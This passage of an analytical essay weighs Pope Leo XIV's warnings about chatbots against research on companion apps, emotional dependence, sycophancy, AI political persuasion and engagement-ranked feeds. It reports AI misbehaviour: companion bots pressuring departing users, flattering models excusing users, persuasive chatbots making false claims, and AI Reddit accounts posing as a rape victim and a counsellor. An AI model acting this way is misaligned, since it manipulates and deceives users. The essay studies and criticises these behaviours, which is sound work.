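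The suspicion of a profit motive is strongest for companion apps, which earn money from subscriptions, purchases and advertising. Flourish, a public benefit corporation that sold no premium extras, never pressured departing users. But it is only one app, and its focus on mental health could explain this just as well. Advertising does not clearly explain the differences among the other five apps either. PolyBuzz and Talkie carried ads and had the highest rates of pressuring departing users, but Chai also carried ads and had the lowest rate. On Character.ai, users create many of the characters, so a boyfriend character may be possessive because another user wrote him that way.

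De Freitas and colleagues do not know whether the clinging farewells come from training, developers' instructions or unplanned side effects. The companies could settle the question by publishing their system prompts, reward signals and user trial results. These would show whether anyone kept the farewells because they held people's attention. Leo asks developers to disclose this kind of design information.

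## What emotional reliance on chatbots does to people

Leo XIV makes several claims in his warning about affectionate chatbots, and the evidence is better for some than for others. He writes that chatbots can shape people's emotional states, and that they do so unseen, as "hidden architects". He fears that people will substitute them for friends, and he thinks that imitated feelings deceive "the most vulnerable" in particular. Some of these claims could be true without the others. For example, a chatbot might cheer someone up every evening, with that person's full knowledge, without changing their friendships.

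### The death of Sewell Setzer III

The best-known case of alleged harm is Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old from Florida who died by suicide in February 2024. He had spent months talking to characters on Character.AI. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google that October. She alleged that the product was designed to make children dependent on it, that one character had drawn her son into a romantic and sexualised relationship, and that the company had failed to protect him when he spoke of suicide.

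In May 2025 a federal judge let most of her claims go ahead. At that stage a judge assumes the allegations are true and asks only whether they would amount to a legal wrong, so the ruling was not a finding about why Sewell died. In October 2025 Character.AI announced a ban on open-ended conversations between under-18s and its characters, which took effect the next month. The ban does not show that the chatbot caused his death either, since a company facing lawsuits and bad publicity has reason to act whether or not its product was to blame.

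Garcia spoke in Rome on 7 November 2025, at the Builders AI Forum. An MIT researcher who retold her story there nearly broke down and apologised for being so emotional, according to Catholic News Agency's *Pope Leo XIV calls on Catholics to lead in ethical AI development* (2025). Leo met Garcia that month, Guzik reported for OSV News. On 13 November he told a conference on children and AI that the young are "particularly vulnerable to manipulation through AI algorithms". He asked for government safeguards but said they would fail without daily work by trained adults, according to Catholic News Service's *Pope calls for greater vigilance over children's access to AI* (2025). His message, published ten weeks later, does not mention Garcia or her son.

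In January 2026 Garcia, Character.AI and Google told the court that they had agreed to settle. No jury weighed the evidence, and no court has ruled on Garcia's allegation that the chatbot contributed to Sewell's death.

Character.AI announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026, as Futurism reported in *Google-Tied AI Startup Once Valued at a Billion Dollars Declares Bankruptcy*. Forty-two attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026). In early December a buyer won the platform at auction with a bid of more than $32 million, which a court still has to approve. Character.AI said when it announced the auction that the service would keep running and that user data would go with it, except for the accounts and data of under-18s. Leo had written in January of AI systems that "catalog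 our thoughts", and the sale would pass such a catalogue of Character.AI's adult users to a new owner.

One death cannot show how a chatbot affects most of its users, or what would have happened without the chatbot. Experiments can provide better evidence because researchers decide who gets which chatbot.

### Four weeks with a friendlier chatbot

The most informative experiment on a chatbot's manner took place in Britain, and several of the researchers work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) had 2,028 adults talk to a chatbot for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. They varied the manner of a single model, Llama 3.1 70B, by adding or subtracting a pattern in its internal calculations. Adding the pattern made the model joke,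 express emotions, claim experiences it had never had and show a friendly interest in the user, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant. The researchers assigned the versions at random, so differences between the groups come from the chatbot's manner or from chance.

| Outcome, on a scale of 0 to 100 | Friendly versions compared with distant ones |
|---|---|
| How engaging the chatbot was | +7.4 |
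| Mood after a conversation | +2.5 |
| Feeling connected and understood | +10.3 |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| Relying on it for problems and advice | +2.7 |
| Intending to seek AI companionship in future | +5.8 |
| Seeing it as a friend rather than a tool | +14.5 |

Leo is therefore right that a chatbot's manner affects people's feelings, though most of these effects are modest. Over the month, the friendly versions' lead in engagement shrank from 11 points in the first session to 4 in the twentieth, as people tired of the friendliness and came to like the plainer models more. But sadness at parting grew. Kirk and colleagues compare this to habits in which people go on wanting something that they enjoy less and less. By their measure, 23% of the participants showed this pattern, and friendly versions produced about one extra case for every 23 people who used them, or one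 for every 11 when people also talked about emotional matters.

The researchers call this pattern a signal of "dependency formation", a strong term given that the main symptom was greater sadness at stopping. Most of the rise in sadness came in the last week, when participants were about to lose daily access, and it also occurred with the distant versions. But a test of behaviour supports the idea of a real attachment. At the end, participants could spend extra time saying goodbye to the chatbot, and 44% did. Their odds of doing so were twice as high as in a separate group of 1,506 people who had talked to it only once, a month before. The researchers had not assigned people to the two groups at random, so some of that difference may have other causes.

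This attachment had no measurable effect on wellbeing. Kirk and colleagues combined standard questionnaires on depression, anxiety, loneliness, general wellbeing and social connection into two scores, one for emotional health and one for social health. After four weeks, people with friendly chatbots had the same emotional health as people with distant ones, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. Their social health did not clearly differ either.

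The subject of the conversations mattered slightly more. Participants who discussed personal and emotional topics ended with slightly worse emotional health than those who discussed British politics. The difference was 0.06 standard deviations, which would move an average person from the 50th percentile to about the 48th. The researchers suspect that those who discussed emotional topics missed a benefit rather than suffered direct harm, because they did no worse than people who had a single conversation.

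People in the experiment became most attached to a moderately friendly chatbot, and the friendliest version put them off, which complicates Leo's focus on "excessively" affectionate chatbots. The researchers also scored 100 models released between 2023 and 2025 and found that models had become steadily friendlier, with the typical 2025 model already fairly close to the level that produced the most attachment. A developer or regulator who looked only for extremely friendly chatbots would miss the ones that people get most attached to.

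### Relief from loneliness

Other researchers have found that chatbots make people less lonely, at least for a while. In one experiment in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), people spent 15 minutes with a chatbot, with another person, on YouTube or doing nothing. The chatbot reduced their loneliness about as much as a person did, and more than YouTube. The analysis covers only 296 of the 601 participants because the rest failed a comprehension check. Most of them failed because of one confusing question, and the results held when the researchers included them.

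Users describe the same relief. Of 14,440 App Store reviews of Replika, 19.5% mentioned loneliness, and 89% of those were positive. Only 0.4% of ChatGPT reviews mentioned loneliness. Reviews are poor evidence of an average effect, since disappointed users may have left without writing one, but they show why many users would find Leo's warning unsympathetic. One Replika user had just been left by a girlfriend and had nobody to talk to about it.

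These results are compatible with the British ones, because fifteen minutes of attention can relieve someone's loneliness that evening without making their life less lonely. In the British experiment, too, people felt better straight after talking to the friendly versions, but the effect shrank over the weeks. Leo does not mention this relief. A fair account of his concern should include it, because people who get nothing from a chatbot have little reason to keep using it.

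### How much of the influence is hidden

Anyone can notice a chatbot's friendly tone. If something is hidden, it must be the tone's effect on the person, and researchers have only indirect evidence about that effect.

Some of the evidence favours Leo. Participants in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* predicted how lonely they would feel after talking to the chatbot and underestimated how much it would help, so they misjudged its effect on their feelings, even though that effect was welcome. In the British experiment, people rated the friendly versions 13 points higher out of 100 on how well they knew them, even when the software had no access to their earlier conversations. After a month with a friendly version, participants were also somewhat more inclined to believe that AI systems are conscious, by 5 points. A single conversation had no such effect, so the change is gradual and people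 can easily miss it.

None of this shows that explaining the effect to people would have helped them resist it. An experiment could test that by warning half the users, and the result would matter for Leo's proposals because he relies heavily on education.

### Why heavy users are lonelier

Leo's fear that chatbots take the place of friends is harder to test. The closest test is a trial run by MIT and OpenAI, which Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*. The researchers asked 981 people to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person to type, speak to a neutral voice or speak to an expressive one, and to discuss personal topics, impersonal ones or whatever they liked. They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and "problematic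 use", meaning compulsive use with bad consequences.

People who talked to ChatGPT for longer each day ended the month lonelier (regression coefficient 0.03), socialised less (−0.05), and showed more dependence (0.10) and problematic use (0.04). Participants chose how long to talk rather than being assigned a time, so those who talked longer may already have differed from the others. The result therefore does not establish that chatbots make people lonely, though news reports can easily present it that way.

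An invented example shows how a link between heavy chatbot use and loneliness can mislead. Of 1,000 users, 200 have recently lost a partner. Among these 200, 60% are lonely and 50% use a chatbot heavily. Among the other 800, 20% are lonely and 10% use it heavily. In this example the chatbot has no effect on anyone, and heavy and light users within each group are equally lonely. Overall, 76 of the 180 heavy users, or 42%, are lonely, compared with 25% of light users. Anyone who surveyed these people would find that heavy users were much lonelier, even though the chatbot did not cause the difference.

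Loneliness can also directly lead people to use chatbots more. *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* analyzes 3,201 conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot. Conversations in which the user expressed loneliness lasted 34 minutes on average, compared with 18 minutes for the others. Loneliness and chatbot use can also reinforce each other, when lonely people turn to a chatbot and then see less of their friends.

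Fang and colleagues adjusted for how lonely each person was at the start, which removes part of the problem but doesn't account for later events, such as a bereavement in the second week. Participants as a whole became very slightly less lonely over the month and socialised very slightly less. The trial had no group that went without a chatbot, so the season or the holidays could explain both changes, as the researchers acknowledge.

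The results for what was randomly assigned are less alarming. Among people who talked for the same length of time, those with the expressive voice were slightly less lonely than those who typed (by 0.03 on a scale of 1 to 4) and less dependent (by 0.11 on a scale of 1 to 5). But the expressive voice also led people to talk for longer, 6.2 minutes a day against 4.4, and comparing people with equal times leaves out any harm from the extra minutes. Typed ChatGPT also gave empathetic replies more often than either voice did.

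Participants also used the chatbot lightly, averaging 5.3 minutes a day. The heaviest user averaged 28 minutes, less than the average lonely conversation on Cleverbot. Participants received $100 for completing the study, according to its companion paper, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), and most had never used a companion chatbot. The trial is therefore weak evidence about people who choose such a chatbot and talk to it for hours.

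*Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 active users of Character.AI, and 439 of them again about a year later. Sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower wellbeing, and less contact with other people statistically mediated the link. This is the path Leo describes, studied over a much longer period than in any of the trials. But the users again chose how much to talk to the chatbot, and nearly two thirds did not return for the second survey. The researchers corrected for the dropouts as well as they could, and the result was the same when they left out 108 people who had stopped using chatbots. I would call the displacement claim no more than plausible for heavy users of companion apps until a study randomly assigns people to cut down.

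### The "world of mirrors"

Leo's main argument against replacing friends with AI systems is that people who do so surround themselves with "a world of mirrors", where everything is made "in our image and likeness". The second phrase comes from Genesis, where God makes human beings in his own image, and Leo applies it to people who make their own company. They lose the chance to meet others, "who are always different from ourselves". He thinks there can be no friendship without that difference, so his argument does not depend on loneliness scores.

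The image of a mirror is not literally accurate, because an LLM is trained on the writing of many people and can give a user an argument or point of view that none of their friends would have thought of. But an LLM has no life of its own. People learn some of what friendship teaches by dealing with a friend who is tired, wants something else or needs help at a bad moment. A developer could program a companion to make demands, but the user could switch it off without letting anyone down.

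Researchers can test a narrower version of the claim, that people get worse at dealing with others when a chatbot sides with them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) began by giving 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and strangers vote on who was in the wrong. The voters had decided against the writer of each post. On average, the models told the writers they were not at fault in 51% of cases.

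The researchers then ran two experiments. In one, 804 people imagined themselves in such a quarrel and read an AI reply that either took their side or agreed with the forum. In the other, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. Afterwards, participants rated on seven-point scales how right they had been and how willing they were to apologise, put things right or change their behaviour.

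| Effect of the flattering AI | Imagined quarrel | Real conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in having been right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Rated quality of the replies | +9% | +9% |

The figures for real conflicts are the better guide to ordinary life, and they are still substantial for one short conversation. The flattering AI also mentioned the other person and their point of view less often, which is close to what Leo means by a mirror. People also trusted it more, which suggests that they did not recognise the flattery.

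Cheng and colleagues measured intentions, so nobody knows how many apologies went unmade. Their comparison also suggests a remedy that Leo does not consider in this passage, which is to make chatbots flatter less. Both groups talked to an AI, and the people whose AI did not flatter them were readier to make peace. Human friends also take sides, and some would do worse than that chatbot. A chatbot therefore need not turn its users away from other people, though this does not answer Leo's deeper objection that there is no person there to meet.

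Leo's remark about systems that catalogue our thoughts has less support. In the British experiment, the chatbot's manner mattered far more than its memory. Giving it access to earlier conversations had no measurable effect on how much people liked it or on their wellbeing.

### Who is most at risk

There is only limited evidence that vulnerable people suffer most. In the MIT and OpenAI trial, people who form strong attachments to others, or who avoid their own emotions, tended to be lonelier at the end. Those who had used companion chatbots before were more dependent. Fang and colleagues present these findings as leads for further research because they did not vary such traits experimentally. Some results suggest the opposite. People who were already dependent early in the trial ended up less dependent with the expressive voice than with text, and older participants became slightly more dependent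 than younger ones.

Users' beliefs about the chatbot may also matter. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025), which reports two studies of companion users, found that psychological impact was most closely associated with how much people saw the companion as acting of its own accord, how strong a one-sided bond they felt, and how much they engaged with it. This fits Leo's worry about chatbots that pass for people, though people who are already affected may also come to see more of a mind in the software.

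Cheng and colleagues found that flattery affected people about equally regardless of personality, age group or attitude to AI, and concluded that anyone can be susceptible. Leo's concern therefore applies to more people than he says.

Trials like these could easily miss rare but serious harm. If a friendly chatbot seriously harmed one user in a thousand, the British experiment would have included about two such people, and the averages would hardly have changed. Its researchers also recruited only adults and monitored their welfare throughout, which a teenager using a chatbot alone cannot count on. The finding of no average effect on wellbeing is therefore no evidence that these chatbots are safe for a 14-year-old in distress.

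### The pope's "best friend" statistic

On 29 November 2026, Leo visited the parish of San Carlo da Sezze in Acilia, a district of Rome. Davide, a 22-year-old parishioner, asked him to encourage the young people of the area and to say something about violence in the world. Leo XIV (2026), in *Visita pastorale alla Parrocchia di San Carlo da Sezze ad Acilia*, first addressed violence as one of the obstacles to finding Christ. He also brought up chatbots, which Davide had not asked about.

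Collins (2026), in *Chatbots can't be real friends, Pope Leo tells young people in Rome*, reports that Leo said he had seen a worrying statistic "not long ago" about a high percentage of young people "who say their best friend is a chatbot". He did not give its source. Collins offers a possible one, *Talk, Trust, and Trade-Offs*, a July 2025 report on American teenagers by the non-profit Common Sense Media. It found that 31% of teens considered conversations with AI companions at least as satisfying as those with real friends, with 21% rating them about the same and 10% rating them higher.

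Those figures do not support Leo's claim about best friends. A teenager can enjoy talking to a chatbot as much as to friends without calling it a friend. It is striking that 10% preferred talking to the chatbot, but they were comparing only conversations, and people also value friends for other things, such as showing up when needed. Leo may have had a different survey in mind, since this one was 16 months old and covered only the United States. Unless the Vatican identifies a source, his claim has no known basis.

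Leo also told the young people that chatbots are "not conscious", which is blunter than anything in the January message. More usefully, he said that a true friend "accepts you as you are, but also invites you to grow". The flattering chatbots in Cheng and colleagues' experiments accepted users as they were but didn't invite them to grow.

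## Whether chatbots persuade people covertly

Leo XIV writes that chatbots built on LLMs are proving "surprisingly effective at covert persuasion through continuous optimization of personalized interaction". He makes three claims here: that chatbots persuade people, that they do it by adapting to each person, and that they do it covertly. Experiments strongly support the first. They give much less support to the idea that personal data make the difference, and they suggest that chatbots persuade people quite well without hiding anything.

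### The Italian phrase "persuasione occulta"

The Vatican's Italian original has "persuasione occulta", and an English version in InfoVaticana's *Leo XIV issues a message for the digital age* (2026) has "hidden persuasion". Italian readers may think of *I persuasori occulti*, the Italian title of *The Hidden Persuaders* (1957), in which the American journalist Vance Packard described how advertisers used psychological research to appeal to desires that consumers did not know they had. Leo does not mention Packard, so the allusion is only a guess. It gains some support from his use of the plainer word "nascosti" a few lines later, when he calls chatbots hidden architects of people's emotions. But Italians commonly call undisclosed advertising "pubblicità occulta", so he could have chosen "occulta" without thinking of the book.

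If Leo did have Packard in mind, the comparison is misleading in one respect. The advertisers Packard described targeted unconscious wishes, while the chatbots in recent experiments persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims.

### How well chatbots persuade

Two large studies of political persuasion came out on 4 December 2025, seven weeks before the message. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025), published in *Science*, reported on 76,977 adults in the UK who rated a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with one of 19 LLMs for nine minutes on average, and rated it again. Their ratings moved about 9.4 points further towards the chatbot's side than those of people who had no such conversation. Talking with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than reading a short message it had written, and at least a third of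 the conversation's effect remained a month later.

The other study, by Lin and colleagues in *Nature*, dealt with real elections. Before the 2024 presidential election, 2,306 Americans talked to a chatbot that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump, according to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025). Smithsonian Magazine's *Can chatting with an AI bot shift our political beliefs* reports that Trump supporters moved almost four points towards Harris on a 100-point scale, and Harris supporters moved more than two points towards Trump. In Canada and Poland, opposition supporters moved by up to 10 points. David Rand, a senior author, told Scientific American that the American shift was "not a huge effect" but substantially bigger than one would expect from campaign advertisements. *AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) puts the realistic effect of political advertising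 on vote choice at less than one percentage point.

Chatbots are now also more persuasive than skilled people, at least in writing. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI models with several groups, including 56 debaters who had reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition. The debaters chose the issues, were paid to research them and could win up to £1,000. The views of people who talked to the AI still shifted 4.6 points further than those of people who talked to a debater. Coaching the debaters with the AI that had beaten them narrowed the gap but did not close it.

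Some of these effects extend to behaviour. In the same series of experiments, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with a chat about a neutral topic, a conversation with AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and a conversation with a professional canvasser raised it by about 7 pence. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that chatbots raised the share of people signing a real petition by more than 10 percentage points. But the conversations that changed opinions most were not the ones that led the most people to act, so a shift on a rating scale is a poor guide to what someone will do.

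Most of the effect on opinions fades. When Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values*, a 2026 study, found that shifts in moral judgments had not faded after two weeks, but it had only about 50 participants.

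### What a shift means for a million people

Suppose a campaign wants to win over a million opponents of some policy, and each percentage point means that 10,000 of them change sides. The table applies the two figures from the 2026 experiments, first if everyone has the conversation and then if only one person in 20 does.

| People who have the conversation | Changed sides straight afterwards (12.9 points) | Still changed months later (1.9 points) |
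|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 129,000 | 19,000 |
| 50,000 | 6,450 | 950 |

The campaign appears to win 129,000 converts at first but may end with 950. That could still decide a very close vote, but only if the other side had no chatbot. The long-term figure is also uncertain, with a margin of error that runs from about 4,000 to 33,000 people if everyone takes part.

The example treats points on a scale as numbers of people, which the experiments do not justify. If everyone's agreement rose from 30 to 42.9, the average would rise by 12.9 points without anyone changing sides. Reported voting intentions are easier to interpret. About one in 25 people in Lin and colleagues' American experiment changed theirs, according to News Central TV's *AI Chatbots Can Sway Voters, Studies Find*. At that rate, 40,000 people in a million would change their voting intentions if all of them talked to the chatbot,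 and 2,000 would if one in 20 did.

### From paid surveys to ordinary life

Participants in these experiments had agreed to talk and were paid for their time. In the 2026 experiments, the typical conversation about a policy lasted 14 minutes. Few people would argue about policy with a campaign's chatbot for that long, and those who would may already care about politics and have firmer opinions. Participants also heard only one side and gave their answer right afterwards. A voter hears from rival campaigns, friends and the news, and may forget the chatbot before election day.

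People often suspect that participants give the answer they think the researchers want. This may explain part of the immediate effect, but, as Hackenburg and colleagues argue, it cannot easily explain a difference that lasts for months.

Chatbots could also be more influential in ordinary life than in a survey. People return to the same chatbot for months and may come to trust it, but nobody knows whether the effects of repeated conversations accumulate or wear off each time. Political campaigns and covert influence operations reportedly already use AI for two-way text conversations with the public. None of the experiments described here measured how people actually voted.

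### Whether personal data make the difference

The best-known evidence that personalisation makes chatbots more persuasive has become weaker since Leo wrote. For *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) arranged 600 short debates on American political and social issues. Each of the 900 participants debated either another person or GPT-4. In half of the debates, the opponent received the participant's age, gender, ethnicity, education, employment status and political affiliation.

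With this information, GPT-4 raised the odds of greater agreement by 81% compared with an ordinary human opponent. In other words, when the two were not equally persuasive, GPT-4 was more persuasive about 64% of the time. Without the information, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than people, and having the information did not measurably help human opponents.

The paper originally stated that GPT-4 with personal data also significantly outperformed GPT-4 without it. This is the comparison that matters for Leo's claim, but it contained a calculation error. *Author Correction* (Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) now puts the difference in odds at 49%, with a margin of error from −3% to +128%, so personal data may have helped a good deal or not at all.

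In the much larger British study of 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues tried several ways of giving models information about the user, including the person's own reasons for holding an opinion. This increased persuasion by 0.43 points on average, and no method increased it by more than one point. In earlier work, Hackenburg and Margetts (2024) found no significant advantage for messages that GPT-4 tailored to individual readers (*Evaluating the persuasive influence of political microtargeting with large language models*), and Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found no clear advantage for tailoring either (*Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*).

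Leo may have meant something broader by "personalized interaction". Any chatbot adapts to a person when it answers the objection they have just typed, even if it knows nothing else about them. In the British study, conversation persuaded people more than a written message did, which gives this reading some support, although Argyle and colleagues found no clear benefit from interaction.

There is better evidence for "continuous optimization" than for personalisation. When Hackenburg and colleagues optimised openly available models to choose replies likely to change people's minds, the effect rose by 2.3 points, compared with only about 0.6 points for commercial models. But somebody has to decide to optimise a chatbot to persuade. As the GPT-4o episode showed, companies have rewarded models for pleasing users, which is a different goal from changing their opinions.

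The number of factual claims a chatbot made mattered most to how persuasive it was. The 2026 experiments tested this by limiting the AI to messages as short and slow as those of the coached debaters, and its advantage over them vanished. A chatbot therefore seems to persuade mainly by producing a lot of relevant material very quickly, and less by knowing whom it is talking to.

### Whether people notice

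Persuasion can be covert when people do not know that they are talking to software, that it is trying to persuade them, or that it has affected them.

In Salvi and colleagues' debates, about three quarters of the people who faced GPT-4 recognised it as an AI. Recognising it did not obviously protect them, since people who believed they had debated an AI moved further towards their opponent's view than people who believed they had debated a human. They may have found it easier to concede to a machine, or very good arguments may have made them suspect that their opponent was an AI.

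Knowing that a chatbot intends to persuade them does not seem to help people much either. Lin and colleagues told their participants that the AI would try to persuade them, and it still did. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, a 2026 shopping experiment, tested disclosure directly with chatbots that promoted certain products. Even with a "Sponsored" label and a warning beforehand, people chose a sponsored product 55.5% of the time, only slightly less often than without them. When the researchers told the chatbot to conceal its intention, the rate fell to 40.7%, probably because a chatbot has to hold back to avoid looking like a salesman. Secrecy therefore made this chatbot less persuasive, contrary to what Leo's phrase suggests.

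People do fail to notice false claims. In the 2026 experiments, participants' sense that their partner had lied or made things up was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false (a correlation of 0.05, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one). Someone can know that a chatbot is arguing for a policy without knowing that a third of its evidence is wrong.

Leo's word "covert" fits best when nobody has announced any persuasion. Hundreds of millions of people talk to general-purpose chatbots every week, sometimes about politics, and Hackenburg and colleagues cite research indicating that these conversations can shift their views. A user who asks for a neutral summary has no particular reason to be on guard. This kind of influence may be more important than that of a campaign's chatbot, but we can learn little about its size from the large experiments on persuasion, because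 their researchers instructed the models to persuade.

### The secret experiment on Reddit

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested covert persuasion outside a survey, on Reddit's r/ChangeMyView forum, without telling its users. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to a comment that changes their view. The Decoder reports in *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* that accounts run with AI posted 1,783 comments on the forum from November 2024 to March 2025.

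*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary summary, reported that 17% of the ordinary AI comments earned a delta, compared with 3% of human comments. The rate was 18% when the software first inferred the poster's age, gender, politics and other traits from old posts, so personal data again made little difference. No user said they suspected that AI had written the comments.

The comparison with people exaggerates the AI's advantage, because the human figure includes every direct reply, even hurried ones, while the software wrote several drafts and posted the best. A delta is also easy to give, and the user may return to the old opinion a week later. Still, the forum's users were not paid participants, and the result shows that AI can argue in public for months without anyone publicly identifying it.

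According to the forum's moderators, the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others (Retraction Watch, *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). The researchers apologised for breaking the forum's rule against AI comments but argued that disclosure would have made the experiment unworkable, that they had checked every comment for harm, and that the subject was important enough to justify breaking the rule. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen".

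According to the moderators, the university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but considered the risks minimal and saw no reason to suppress the results. The university told 404 Media that its ethics committee had recommended changes beforehand, but only as advice (*Reddit issuing formal legal demands against researchers who conducted secret AI experiment*). Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish.

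Part of their defence is reasonable, because people on this forum ask others to change their minds. But these users had not agreed to take part in an experiment or asked for invented life stories. An argument about teachers' pay is equally good whoever makes it, but a survivor's account of a rape is worthless as evidence if the rape never happened.

### When argument becomes manipulation

Defenders of persuasive AI can reply that changing people's minds with facts and arguments is legitimate. Argyle writes in *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence* that democratic government depends on persuasion, but that this ideal works only if people can consider reliable information about many positions. Chatbots have also talked people out of conspiracy theories. Leo does not mention such cases, and his word "covert" makes them easy to overlook.

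Persuasion becomes manipulation when it works by preventing people from judging for themselves. One test is whether they would keep their new opinion after learning who was arguing, for whom, and which claims were false. Lin and colleagues' chatbots would mostly pass, because participants knew what the chatbots were for and most of the claims were accurate. The false claims are still a problem. Chatbots arguing for right-leaning candidates made more of them in all three countries, although the researchers had told every chatbot to stick to facts.

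The invented witnesses on Reddit fail this test. A chatbot would also fail it if people took it for a neutral adviser when its owner had instructed it to favour one side, even if everything it wrote was true. Lawyers also choose the facts that suit their case, but everyone in court knows whom they represent.

The volume of information is a harder case. In the 2026 experiments, the AI made about 37 checkable claims in a typical conversation, or roughly one every 23 seconds, which is faster than anyone can verify them. The additional claims may persuade people because they weigh each one, or because a longer list is more likely to include the one argument that matters to them. Both would be legitimate if the claims were true. But people may also assume that a long list means a strong case, without thinking about the claims themselves. Hackenburg and colleagues could not tell which explanation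 is right.

False claims are easier to judge, and persuasive chatbots often make them. In the 2025 British study, 62% of an updated GPT-4o's claims were accurate when researchers told it to emphasise information, compared with 78% under other instructions. But the falsehoods themselves do not seem to persuade people. When Hackenburg and colleagues told a model to make things up, it made more false claims but was no more persuasive. A different kind of training made models more accurate without making them measurably less persuasive. Developers may therefore be able to make chatbots honest with very little loss of persuasiveness.

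## Social media feeds, AI assistants and independent thinking

Under the heading "Do not renounce your ability to think", Leo XIV worries that people can stop judging for themselves even when nobody is trying to persuade them. He blames social media feeds first, then AI assistants.

Leo says there is "abundant evidence" that engagement-driven feeds reward quick emotions and penalise reflection. He doesn't mention bubbles and polarisation until the next sentence, but readers could easily think "abundant evidence" covers polarisation too, for which the evidence is much weaker.

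### How an angry post outranks a careful one

In April 2023 Twitter's algorithm predicted ten kinds of engagement for each post, including reposts, replies and lingering for at least two minutes, according to Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023), in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*. TikTok's reportedly predicted how long people would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. A simple formula of this kind multiplies each prediction by a weight and adds up the results:

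score = a × chance of a click + b × chance of a reply + c × expected minutes of viewing

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a platform sets a at 1, b at 10 and c at 2, and has to rank two posts about a new rent law. One explains the law carefully, and the other accuses the party behind it of hating tenants.

| Post | Chance of a click | Chance of a reply | Expected minutes | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
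| Careful | 20% | 1% | 0.5 | 0.2 + 0.1 + 1.0 = 1.3 |
| Angry | 10% | 12% | 0.2 | 0.1 + 1.2 + 0.4 = 1.7 |

The angry post ranks first, although fewer people open it and they spend less than half as long on it. Many of the replies may come from people who think it unfair, but the formula gives an objection the same weight as a thank-you. The high weight on replies is enough to produce this result, even if nobody at the platform decided to promote anger. If the platform halved that weight, the careful post would rank first, with a score of 1.25 to the angry post's 1.1.

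### What engagement ranking promotes

Milli and colleagues checked what Twitter's real algorithm promoted. In February 2023 they collected the first ten tweets it would have shown each of 806 users, and the ten most recent tweets from accounts the user followed. Each user then judged these tweets in random order.

The tweets selected by the algorithm expressed more anger (by 0.47 standard deviations), more partisanship (0.24) and more hostility towards political opponents (0.24). Among political tweets alone, the difference in anger was 0.75. Readers felt angrier, sadder and more anxious after reading the selected tweets, but also slightly happier. Leo's broad phrase "quick emotions" therefore fits these results better than the common complaint that algorithms reward only outrage.

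People rated the political tweets in the algorithmic feed lower than those in the chronological feed, even though Twitter's own tests had found that the algorithm kept users on the site longer.

This is good evidence that engagement ranking favours emotion beyond what users choose when they decide whom to follow, though it comes from one platform over two weeks. But Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues (2024), in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes*, found that hostile political posts on X (formerly Twitter) drew no more engagement than moderate ones, while political posts in general drew more than other posts. About a third of the political posts their participants saw were hostile or antidemocratic. An algorithm could therefore spread hostility partly by promoting political posts, since many of them are hostile.

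The claim that feeds penalise reflection is plausible but less well tested. Milli and colleagues measured emotion and partisanship, not thoughtfulness. A ranking formula that counts viewing time may even help long, careful posts, depending on how much weight it gives each signal.

Leo's claim that algorithms impose "bubbles" on people is harder to defend. When Milli and colleagues ranked the same tweets by what users said they wanted to see, anger and partisanship fell, but mainly because tweets from the other political side dropped out. People may therefore choose tighter bubbles than the algorithm creates. However, users had only about 20 tweets to choose from, half of them selected for engagement, and they might have welcomed more civil tweets from political opponents.

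### Whether feeds increase polarisation

Researchers often measure polarisation by asking people to rate how warmly they feel towards each political party, from 0 to 100 degrees. A wider gap between someone's ratings of their own party and the other one means more polarisation.

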